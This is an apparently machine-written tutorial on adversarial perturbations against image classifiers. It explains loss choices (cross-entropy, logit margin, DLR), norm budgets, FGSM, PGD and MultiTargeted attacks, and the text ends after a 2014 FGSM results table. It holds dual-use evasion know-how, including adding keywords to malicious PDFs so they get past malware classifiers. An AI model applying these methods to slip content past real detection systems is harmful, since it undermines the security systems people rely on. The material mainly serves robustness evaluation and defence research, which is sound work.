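# How adversarial perturbations raise classification loss and change an image's predicted class

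## Image classifiers, class boundaries and small perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed so that an image classifier assigns the image to the wrong class. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "ostrich". People usually can't tell the changed image from the original.

Research on adversarial perturbations of deep networks began in 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They reported that for every network they studied and every image they tried, they could find a very similar image that the network misclassified. They called these images "adversarial examples". According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), the group was trying to visualise what networks learn by searching for the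 smallest change to an image that would cause an error. They expected to see the object or its background change, and were surprised that the changes they found were almost imperceptible.

Small perturbations computed to cause misclassification can lower a classifier's accuracy far more than much larger random noise. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey-scale pixels. They scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and measured each change by its standard deviation, roughly the typical change per pixel. Computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier and a small neural network to 0%. Gaussian noise (an independent random change to each pixel) with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white, still left 51% accuracy, even though a person could hardly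 read the digits.

The search looked for changes large enough to make the classifier fail on every image, so the small size of those changes matters more than the 0% result. The model behind the 51% is also unnamed. Szegedy and colleagues ran a tighter comparison on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. Computed changes averaging 0.065 made it fail on every training image, while Gaussian noise of 0.3, more than four times as large, produced errors on 4.3%. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. They also altered pictures of unrelated things so that AlexNet, a 2012 network for colour photographs, classified them as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

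Biggio's group, working in computer security, arrived at much the same method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) credits both groups with finding it independently in 2013. Security researchers had known since 2004 that spammers could defeat linear spam filters by changing a few well-chosen words, but some hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. As Biggio and Roli recount, one team reported in 2013 that its most aggressive evasion strategy had worked on only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against a nonlinear classifier, and guessed that the nonlinearity was the reason. That strategy was suited to linear classifiers, and Biggio's group asked what would happen if the attacker instead followed the nonlinear classifier's gradient, which gives the direction in which the output changes fastest.

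Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and neural networks with one hidden layer in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013. On MNIST, they altered a "3" so that a linear support vector machine classified it as a "7", although it only weakly resembled one. They also ran a more practical test on malware detection in PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove them. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear classifier.

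The neural networks in that test seemed much more robust. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero and gives the search almost no direction. When they added a term that pulled the file towards typical legitimate files, the search succeeded far more often, so part of the apparent robustness was a failure of the search.

### From pixel values to a predicted class

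A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An MNIST digit has 784 of them, one per pixel. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The image is therefore a vector $x$, a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are values. If every value lies between 0 and 1, all possible images fill a box in that space. A perturbation $\delta$ is another vector of the same length, and adding it moves the image from $x$ to $x+\delta$.

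The network turns the image into one raw score per class, the logit $z_i(x)$ for class $i$. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

Two quantities measure how well the network does on an image whose correct class is $c$. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class and the logarithm is natural. The loss is near zero when $p_c$ is near one and grows without limit as $p_c$ falls towards zero. The logit margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, $z_c - \max_{i \neq c} z_i$. A negative margin means the network has misclassified the image.

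Suppose a network sorts images into three classes and is given a photograph of a cat. The numbers below are invented, and the logits are assumed to change linearly as the perturbation grows.

| | Original image | Five sixths of the perturbation | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.0 | 1.4, 1.6, 0.0 |
| Probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.49, 0.10 |
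| Cross-entropy loss | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Logit margin | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Predicted class | cat | tie | dog |

In the middle column, the image is on the decision boundary between cat and dog, the set of inputs for which the two classes tie for the highest score. The cat's probability falls only slightly over the last sixth of the perturbation, from 0.45 to 0.41, but the predicted class changes because it is always the class with the highest score.

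### The gradient with respect to the pixels

An attacker finds such a perturbation with the same tools that trained the network. Training adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers $\theta$ that determine its output, to make the loss small. Lecture notes from MIT put the attack in the same terms: hold the weights fixed and optimise over the input. In their simplest form the two updates are

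$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, c) \qquad \text{(training)}$$

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \, \nabla_x L(\theta, x, c) \qquad \text{(attack)}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ and $\alpha$ set the length of the step. The training gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ has one entry for each weight, and in practice averages over many images. The attack gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each pixel value of one image. If the entry for some pixel is 0.5, then brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. The chain rule of calculus, applied backwards through the layers, yields both gradients, so anyone who can train a network already has nearly everything needed to attack it.

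A linear classifier for two classes computes $g(x) = \langle w, x \rangle + b$, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to the input is the weight vector $w$, which is the same for every input. In the PDF experiment of Biggio and colleagues, the attack on a linear classifier therefore kept adding the keyword with the largest weight until it reached the permitted maximum, then moved on to the next. A deep network's gradient changes with the input, so the attacker has to recompute it for each image and at each step.

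### Measuring the size of a change

Without a limit on $\delta$ the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog. Researchers set the limit with a norm, a formula that turns the whole vector of changes into one number. Two norms dominate work on images:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

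The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so limiting it doesn't restrict how many values change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to a few pixels can have the same L2 norm as a small change to all of them. Biggio and colleagues instead limited the sum of the absolute changes, and some attacks limit only the number of altered pixels. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest size allowed in the chosen norm.

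A common L-infinity budget is 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets each value move up or down by at most 8 steps. A red value of 120 can range from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 can only range from 0 to 11 because colour values can't be negative. The green and blue values of the same pixel can change independently within the same limit.

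Budgets are conventions and differ between datasets. *The LogBarrier Adversarial Attack* (Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman, 2019) uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (colour images of 32 by 32 pixels) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), but 0.3 (about 76/255) for MNIST.

L2 budgets are harder to compare across image sizes, because the L2 length of the same per-pixel change grows with the number of pixels. If every value changes by the full 8/255, the L2 length is about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 12 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. (The MNIST changes of standard deviation 0.06 also have an L2 length of about 1.7, which is 0.06 times 28, the square root of 784.) Biggio and Roli make the same point about an attack that caused a robot's vision system to classify a bottle of laundry detergent as a cup. The change became barely visible only above an L2 distance of 150 to 200, and they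 warn that such values depend on the image size.

None of these norms measures what a person notices. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, say that researchers mostly use norms because human vision is so difficult to capture in a metric. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel produces a large norm, because the values along every sharp edge change a great deal, yet nobody will notice the shift. A faint regular pattern can stand out against a clear sky even at a small L-infinity size, while the same pattern would be invisible in grass. Finlay and colleagues count even visible changes as small, provided a person can still classify the image correctly. A norm is a useful stand-in for human perception because it takes little computation, and a small enough limit on it keeps the image recognisable.

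### Two optimisation problems

With a loss and a norm in hand, there are two ways to state the attacker's task. One fixes the budget and makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_\delta \; L(x+\delta, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The other asks for the smallest change that produces a wrong class:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i z_i(x+\delta) \neq c, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

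Here $n$ is the number of pixel values, and the condition $x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$ keeps the result a valid image.

Finlay and colleagues call the loss a "proxy for misclassification". If the loss is large at the perturbed image, they hope the predicted class is wrong too. Researchers use this proxy because the condition in the minimum-change problem is hard to enforce, and in 2019 Finlay's group described maximising the loss as by far the most popular approach. Their own attack minimised the change directly. On one CIFAR-10 network, with changes limited to 8/255, it caused errors on 98.7% of images, against 75.8% for an attack that repeatedly stepped up the loss gradient. On ImageNet, where their attack had to push the correct class out of the network's top five, it succeeded on 95.2% of images, against 99.6% for the gradient attack. They ran the gradient attack at a software library's default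 settings, so these figures don't establish which formulation is better.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues used a numerical search to approximate the smallest change that would alter the predicted class. Biggio's group instead fixed a maximum distance and pushed the classifier's score as far as possible within it, because a defender could stop an attack that only just crosses the boundary by slightly moving the decision threshold. Biggio and Roli later argued that minimum changes are good for studying how sensitive a classifier is, but that a security test should assume the attacker uses the full distance allowed. That seems right, though the two problems are closely linked. If researchers knew the smallest sufficient change for every test image, they could calculate the classifier's accuracy at any maximum distance by counting the images that need a larger change. In practice they never know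 it exactly, because a successful attack proves that some perturbation of that size works, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor.

Both problems as written describe an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack seeks a chosen class, as when Szegedy's group turned everything into an ostrich. In the loss formulation, the attacker then lowers the cross-entropy loss computed for the chosen class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. The smallest targeted change can never be smaller than the smallest untargeted change, because reaching the chosen class is itself one way of being wrong. In the three-class example the dog's logit starts 1.0 below the cat's and the fox's 2.0 below, so an untargeted attack would probably end at dog. (The vocabulary varies. Biggio and Roli write "error-specific" and "error-generic" for this distinction, and keep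 "targeted" for attacks on particular samples.)

Everything so far also assumes that the attacker can compute $\nabla_x L$, which requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model and its gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees at most the model's outputs, either the scores or just the predicted class. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, and explains that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows that the inputs are pixels and that a network that tells animals apart was trained on pictures of animals. That can be enough to build a substitute model and compute the perturbation on it, since some perturbations computed on one network also fool others.

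## How the loss relates to the predicted class

Suppose a three-class network gives an image probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, with the correct class listed first. It classifies the image correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.916. If it gives a second image probabilities of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.00, it misclassifies that image, but the loss is only 0.713. This can happen because the loss depends only on the correct class's probability, while the predicted class also depends on whether any other probability is larger. If both images were within the budget, an attacker who kept the one with the higher loss would keep the correctly classified one and conclude that the attack had failed.

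### Where the loss leaves the class open

Simple bounds show how far the two can come apart. Take a network with $K$ classes. If it classifies the image correctly, $p_c$ is at least as large as each of the other probabilities. Since all $K$ of them sum to one, $p_c$ is at least $1/K$. If the network misclassifies the image, some other class has a probability at least as large as $p_c$. Those two can't sum to more than one, so $p_c$ is at most $1/2$. In terms of the loss,

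$$\text{correct} \;\Rightarrow\; L \le \log K, \qquad\qquad \text{misclassified} \;\Rightarrow\; L \ge \log 2 \approx 0.693$$

A loss below $\log 2$ therefore guarantees a correct prediction, and a loss above $\log K$ guarantees a wrong one. With two classes, these bounds are equal, so the loss determines whether the prediction is correct. The upper bound is 1.10 with three classes, 2.30 with ten, and 6.91 with the thousand classes commonly used for ImageNet. With a thousand classes, the predicted class can have a probability barely above 0.001.

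Writing the loss in terms of logits shows what happens between the bounds. Dividing the softmax formula through by $e^{z_c}$ gives

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne c} e^{z_i - z_c}\Big)$$

If $m$ is the logit margin, the largest term in the sum is $e^{-m}$ and there are $K-1$ terms, so

$$\log(1 + e^{-m}) \;\le\; L \;\le\; \log\big(1 + (K-1)e^{-m}\big)$$

On the decision boundary, $m = 0$ and the bounds on the loss are $\log 2$ and $\log K$. The loss is near the lower bound when one wrong class holds almost all of the remaining probability, and near the upper bound when many wrong classes share it evenly. An attack can therefore raise the loss by slightly increasing the probabilities of several wrong classes, even if none of them exceeds that of the correct class.

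Lowering the training loss limits the classification error because the loss is chosen to be an upper bound on that error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that researchers choose a differentiable bound because the error itself is a step function, which provides no useful gradient. Cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$ is such a bound, since it is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong. An attacker raises this bound, which doesn't guarantee that the error increases.

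*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) cites a 2024 result that maximising cross-entropy over the allowed perturbations need not produce a misclassified image, even when one exists. *SDM* (2026), which proposes a new attack, reports such cases in practice and calls them "high-loss non-adversarial examples". It tested projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps up the loss gradient while staying within the budget. For some images, PGD ended at a high loss with the class unchanged, while other methods found misclassified images with a lower loss. By the bounds above, both losses in each such pair lie between $\log 2$ and $\log K$. The later stages of the SDM attack replace cross-entropy with a ratio of probability differences, meant to raise the probability that a wrong class can reach.

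### Why the gradient vanishes when the network is confident

Cross-entropy has a second weakness, which appears at the start of the search. Written out, the loss is $L = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class (the "one-hot" label). For the cat photograph with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the gradient is $(-0.33,\ 0.24,\ 0.09)$. The loss rises fastest when the cat's logit falls and the other logits rise in proportion to their probabilities. The chain rule carries this back to the pixels:

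$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \ne c} p_i \,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_c\big)$$

Each term in the sum is a direction that closes the gap between the correct class and one wrong class, weighted by that wrong class's probability. The weights add up to $1 - p_c$, so the gradient shrinks toward zero as the network becomes certain of the correct class.

With two classes and a logit gap of 20, the wrong class has a probability of $1/(1+e^{20})$, or about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and the entries of the gradient are no larger than that. Multiplying all the logits by 10 keeps their order the same for every image, so no predicted class changes, but the gap grows to 200 and the wrong class's probability falls to about $10^{-87}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't hold positive numbers smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero and the search has no direction to follow.

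Rounding causes errors even before that. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ away from it, so at a gap of 20 the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1. A program that then subtracts 1 gets zero for the correct class's entry, although the wrong class's entry stays nonzero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies such errors in cross-entropy attacks and describes a loss designed to reduce them, MIFPE (Minimizing Floating-Point Error).

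Many attacks with an L-infinity budget use only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny positive entry has the same effect as a large one. Taking the sign doesn't help once an entry has become zero, because the sign of zero is zero.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a published CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.3% of unperturbed test images correctly. PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a budget of 0.031, reduced accuracy only to 78.9%, so the network appeared highly robust. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. When they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, the same attack became far more effective. Their full set of attacks reduced accuracy to 40.2%.

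That network came from a paper proposing a defence, but ordinary training can produce the same problem. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, point out that large weights widen the gaps between logits, and that unregularised training does not keep the weights small. They found that many of the images on which attacks failed had a loss below $10^{-8}$. To fix this, they retried those images with the second most likely class as a target. On one ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 4/255, this reduced accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%. Accuracy under the fast gradient sign method (a single step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the gradient) fell from 28.66% to 9.93%.

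The PGD comparison is fairer because Lee and Chandrakasan gave the plain attack as many tries as the corrected one. The single-step attack has no random start, so some of its improvement may come from a second attempt. Results on a simpler network also supported their explanation. The remedy lowered accuracy under the single-step attack by 8.71 points when the network was trained without a penalty on large weights, and by 4.48 points when it was trained with one.

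Choosing a target helps because the gradient of the targeted loss fades near the end of the search, whereas the untargeted gradient fades at the start. For a target class $t$, the attacker lowers $-\log p_t$, whose derivative with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i - 1$ if $i$ is the target and $p_i$ otherwise. At the start, $p_t$ is close to zero and the correct class's probability $p_c$ is close to one, so the derivative is about $-1$ for the target and $+1$ for the correct class, however confident the network is. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, track the gradient through the whole search and show that it approaches zero once the network is confident in the target class. Targeted cross-entropy can therefore move an image across the decision boundary but has difficulty moving it much further.

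### Replacing the loss with the logit margin

A more direct solution is to drop the probabilities and work with the logits. An untargeted attack can raise

$$\max_{i \ne c} z_i - z_c$$

which is the logit margin with its sign reversed, and so is positive exactly when the network is wrong. For the two images at the start of this section, the expression is $-0.13$ and $+0.04$, so it ranks them correctly where cross-entropy did not. Its derivative is $+1$ for the leading wrong class and $-1$ for the correct class whatever the gap between them, so confidence doesn't weaken it.

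Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made this quantity a standard part of attacks. Their version is targeted, and the attacker lowers it:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

With the confidence parameter $\kappa$ set to zero, $f$ falls to zero when the target's logit equals the highest other logit, and it stays there if the target's lead grows. Further steps of the search can then make the change to the image smaller. With $\kappa = 5$, $f$ keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 5. Carlini and Wagner used $\kappa = 0$ for their main attacks and larger values when they wanted the perturbed image to also fool a second network.

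They chose this function after comparing seven. Each attack minimised the size of the change plus a constant times the function, and they searched over values of the constant to find the smallest change that worked. These are their results for 1,000 MNIST cases with randomly chosen targets, using one of the three methods they tried for keeping pixel values valid.

| Function the attack lowers | Success rate | Mean L2 size of successful changes |
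|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target class | 100% | 4.35 |
| Best other probability minus the target's, never below zero | 44% | 3.22 |
| Smoothed version of that probability difference | 44% | 3.47 |
| Amount by which the target's probability falls short of 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Another logarithmic function of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Best other logit minus the target's, never below zero | 100% | 3.47 |
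| Smoothed version of that logit difference | 100% | 3.53 |

Cross-entropy succeeded every time, but its changes were about 25% larger than those from the logit difference. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of the seven loss functions, which is true here only of the size of the successful changes. The probability differences failed in more than half of the cases, and their small average changes include only the cases where they succeeded.

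Carlini and Wagner observe that along a straight line from the original image to the adversarial one, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and then steep. They explain that no single constant can balance a function of this shape against the size of the change throughout the search. A constant large enough to get the search moving is far too large near the boundary, where the size of the change no longer affects the search.

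This explains the results well for the functions built on raw probabilities. They apply the same argument to cross-entropy, where it is less convincing because the gradient of targeted cross-entropy is strong at the start, as derived above. Their printed formula for cross-entropy also has the wrong sign for a function the attack is meant to minimize, so it is hard to tell which version they ran. The advantage of the logit difference doesn't depend on that explanation, and they found the same ranking on CIFAR-10.

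*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes a stubborn case of the problem with cross-entropy. An attack using that loss had an L-infinity budget of 255/255, which permits any image, but it failed to bring one network's accuracy to zero even after extensive tuning. At that budget, the fault must lie in the search. The researchers switched to a loss they call a modified difference of logits ratio, although its formula is just the logit margin with its sign reversed.

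### The difference of logits ratio

The logit margin still depends on the scale of the logits. If every logit is ten times larger, so are the margin and its gradient, and Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle still disrupt an attack. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes the dependence by dividing by another difference:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_c - \max_{i \ne c} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

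Here $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third highest, so the formula needs at least three classes. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant scales both differences by that constant. Neither operation changes the predicted class.

For the cat photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, the ratio is $-(2-1)/(2-0) = -0.5$. With logits of 20, 10 and 0 it is still $-0.5$. At the tie it is zero, and for the fully perturbed image, with logits 1.4, 1.6 and 0, it is $+0.125$. While the prediction is correct, the ratio lies between $-1$ and 0. It is higher in this range when the two leading classes are close together and well ahead of the third, so the search concentrates on one rival class.

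Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 networks, nearly all from papers proposing defences, using a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. They measured robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% for cross-entropy, 49.46% for the logit margin and 48.53% for the ratio.

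Nine of the 43 networks account for practically the whole gap in those averages between cross-entropy and the ratio, and on the other 34 the two losses are about level. The most extreme network kept 85.58% accuracy when attacked with cross-entropy, but less than 1% with either of the logit-based losses. On a well-known network from Madry and colleagues, trained on perturbed images, cross-entropy was slightly the strongest of the three, leaving 44.6% accuracy compared with about 46% for the others. For networks trained to resist L2 perturbations, the choice of loss hardly mattered.

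So the ratio's main advantage is that it fails less badly. Attacks using the logit margin left one network with up to 21 percentage points more accuracy than attacks using the ratio, and never beat the ratio by more than 5 points. On classifiers with a random component, cross-entropy beat the ratio in all nine of Croce and Hein's comparisons. Such a classifier may give different answers to the same image, so an image that barely crosses the decision boundary may still be classified correctly on another run. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the correct class's probability down after the prediction has changed, which makes that less likely.

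### Attacking one wrong class at a time

Even a loss that identifies misclassification exactly can lead a search to the wrong place. The untargeted logit loss follows whichever wrong class is currently in the lead, and that class may be one that no allowed perturbation can bring to the top. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, show this with a classifier that has a single input value and three classes. The following invented numbers reproduce their example. Let the change $\delta$ range from $-1$ to 1, and let the two wrong classes trail or lead the correct one by

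$$z_1 - z_0 = -1 + 0.9\,\delta \qquad\qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1 - 1.1\,\delta$$

Class 1 is never predicted, because its difference only reaches $-0.1$, at $\delta = 1$. Class 2 is predicted at $\delta = -1$, where its difference is $+0.1$. For any positive $\delta$, class 1 has the larger difference, so an untargeted search that starts there moves to $\delta = 1$ and stops at a correctly classified input. A random start has a 50% chance of being positive, and using two random starts raises the success rate to 75%. Running a targeted search for each wrong class always succeeds.

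Gowal and colleagues call the method of targeting each wrong class in turn MultiTargeted. They prove that one search per wrong class always finds the best perturbation if the set of allowed perturbations is convex (as it is for the usual norms) and the logits are linear functions of the input over that whole set. The difference between two linear logits is also linear, so a search that maximizes it can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. The untargeted loss is the maximum of several such differences, so it can have local maxima where a search gets stuck. Cross-entropy can also have such local maxima, even on a linear classifier.

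They also tested a million random linear classifiers with three classes, giving the untargeted attack two starts. The untargeted attack succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that some perturbation could push into a wrong class. It succeeded on 92.39% of the inputs for which only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, and on all of those for which both were. Targeting therefore helps most when few wrong classes are reachable, which is likely for a network that is already hard to attack.

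Real networks aren't linear, and the measured gains from MultiTargeted vary. With equal numbers of gradient computations, Gowal and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the Madry group's CIFAR-10 network to 44.05% with MultiTargeted and 44.51% with a carefully tuned untargeted attack. On that group's MNIST network, the untargeted attack was slightly better, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network behaves much less linearly around each image, so extra random starts helped more than extra targets.

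Croce and Hein adapted their ratio for a chosen target:

$$\text{Targeted DLR} = -\,\frac{z_c - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The new denominator keeps the loss from becoming constant when the correct class ranks first and the target third. In that case, the old denominator would equal the numerator, so the loss would stay at $-1$ and its gradient would be zero.

In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted ratio gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one. The largest difference was 12.48 points, for a network with a robust accuracy of 48.41% under the untargeted ratio and 35.93% under the targeted one. The targeted attack tried nine classes while the untargeted one had five random starts, so some of the gain may come from the additional runs. On MNIST, the untargeted ratio was stronger for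 six of nine networks.

Targeting every wrong class takes more computation as the number of classes grows, and on ImageNet it would need 999 runs per image. Researchers therefore usually target only the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. Gowal and colleagues found that targeting the top two was enough to beat untargeted PGD on all three of their ImageNet networks. The choice of loss also affected how those networks compared. A network with added layers for removing noise from its internal signals seemed more robust than a standard one under untargeted PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

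Other researchers have changed the loss partway through the search. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a method that uses only one of the two logits in the margin for the first half of the steps and both for the second half. The next restart begins with the other logit. Another method adds the squared difference between the perturbed and original images' logits to the margin and gradually reduces that term's weight to zero.

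## Raising the loss by gradient steps

After choosing a loss, an attacker looks for a perturbation within the budget that makes it large. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network because the loss depends on thousands of pixel values in a complicated way, so attacks use the gradient instead. The gradient predicts changes in the loss accurately only very close to the current image. The simplest attack still uses it to take a single step across the whole budget, while stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

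### The fast gradient sign method

Let $g = \nabla_x L(x, c)$ be the gradient at the original image. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta, c) \approx L(x, c) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

An L-infinity budget limits each $\delta_i$ separately to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum on its own. If $g_i$ is positive, $g_i\delta_i$ is largest at $\delta_i = \epsilon$. If $g_i$ is negative, it is largest at $\delta_i = -\epsilon$. Either way the term contributes $\epsilon|g_i|$, which gives

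$$\delta = \epsilon \,\text{sign}(g), \qquad \text{predicted rise in the loss} = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient computation. The method moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient entry by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of that entry's sign, however small the entry is. If a value is too close to 0 or 1 to move that far, the attacker stops it at the limit. The result still raises the linear approximation of the loss as much as possible, because each value has its own permitted interval and moves as far as that interval allows.

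With an L2 budget, the pixel values share one total length, so the attacker should spend more of it where the gradient is large. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ can't exceed $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, and that it reaches this limit when $\delta$ points along $g$. The best change is therefore

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{predicted rise in the loss} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

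For an image with two pixel values and a loss gradient of $(3, 4)$, a budget of 1 gives the change $(1, 1)$ under L-infinity, with a predicted loss increase of 7, and $(0.6, 0.8)$ under L2, with a predicted increase of 5. The L-infinity change also has a larger L2 length (1.41 rather than 1), so the difference doesn't show that one kind of attack is stronger.

A targeted attack lowers the loss computed for the target class $t$, so the sign is reversed:

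$$\delta = -\epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big)$$

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used this version with the network's lowest-probability class as the target.

### A linear example with 3,072 pixel values

In a linear classifier, small changes to each pixel can add up to a different predicted class. Suppose a classifier separates two classes by a score $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$ and predicts the first class when the score is positive. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels in colour, so each has 3,072 values. The remaining numbers are invented. Every weight is either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, an image of the first class has a score of $+0.5$, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314. Suppose also that no pixel value is close enough to 0 or 1 for those limits to matter.

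Raising the loss here means lowering the score, so FGSM moves each value by 0.0314 against the sign of its weight. Each change lowers the score by $0.0314 \times 0.01 = 0.000314$. Together, the 3,072 changes lower it by 0.96, from 0.5 to about $-0.46$, and the predicted class changes. Moving each value by just over 4/255 would have been enough to change the class.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each value moves up or down by 0.0314, the noise has the same L-infinity and L2 size as the FGSM change. Each value still shifts the score by 0.000314, but about half of the shifts are upward and half downward, so they mostly cancel. Because the shifts are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total shift grows with the square root of the number of values. Here it is $0.000314 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.017. A shift of 0.5 would be almost 29 standard deviations,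 which in practice never happens.

The ratio of 0.96 to 0.017 is about 55, the square root of 3,072. For $n$ values with weights of equal size $m$, the FGSM change moves the score by $\epsilon m n$ and the noise by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, so the ratio is about $\sqrt{n}$. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it would be 388. When weights differ in size, as real weights do, the ratio is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ (the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean length), which is at most $\sqrt{n}$ and becomes small if a few weights dominate.

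Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument about the growth of $\epsilon m n$. They proposed that deep networks are close enough to linear for the argument to apply to them too, but other researchers have disputed this.

### What FGSM did to classifiers in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on several classifiers of the time, including maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, and RBF networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular pattern. Confidence here means the average probability that a classifier gave to its wrong answers.

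| Data and classifier | Budget | Error rate under FGSM | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, only 3s and 7s, linear classifier | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| MNIST, linear softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST, twelve maxout networks together | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| MNIST, RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 0.1 (different scale) | 87.15% | 96.6% |

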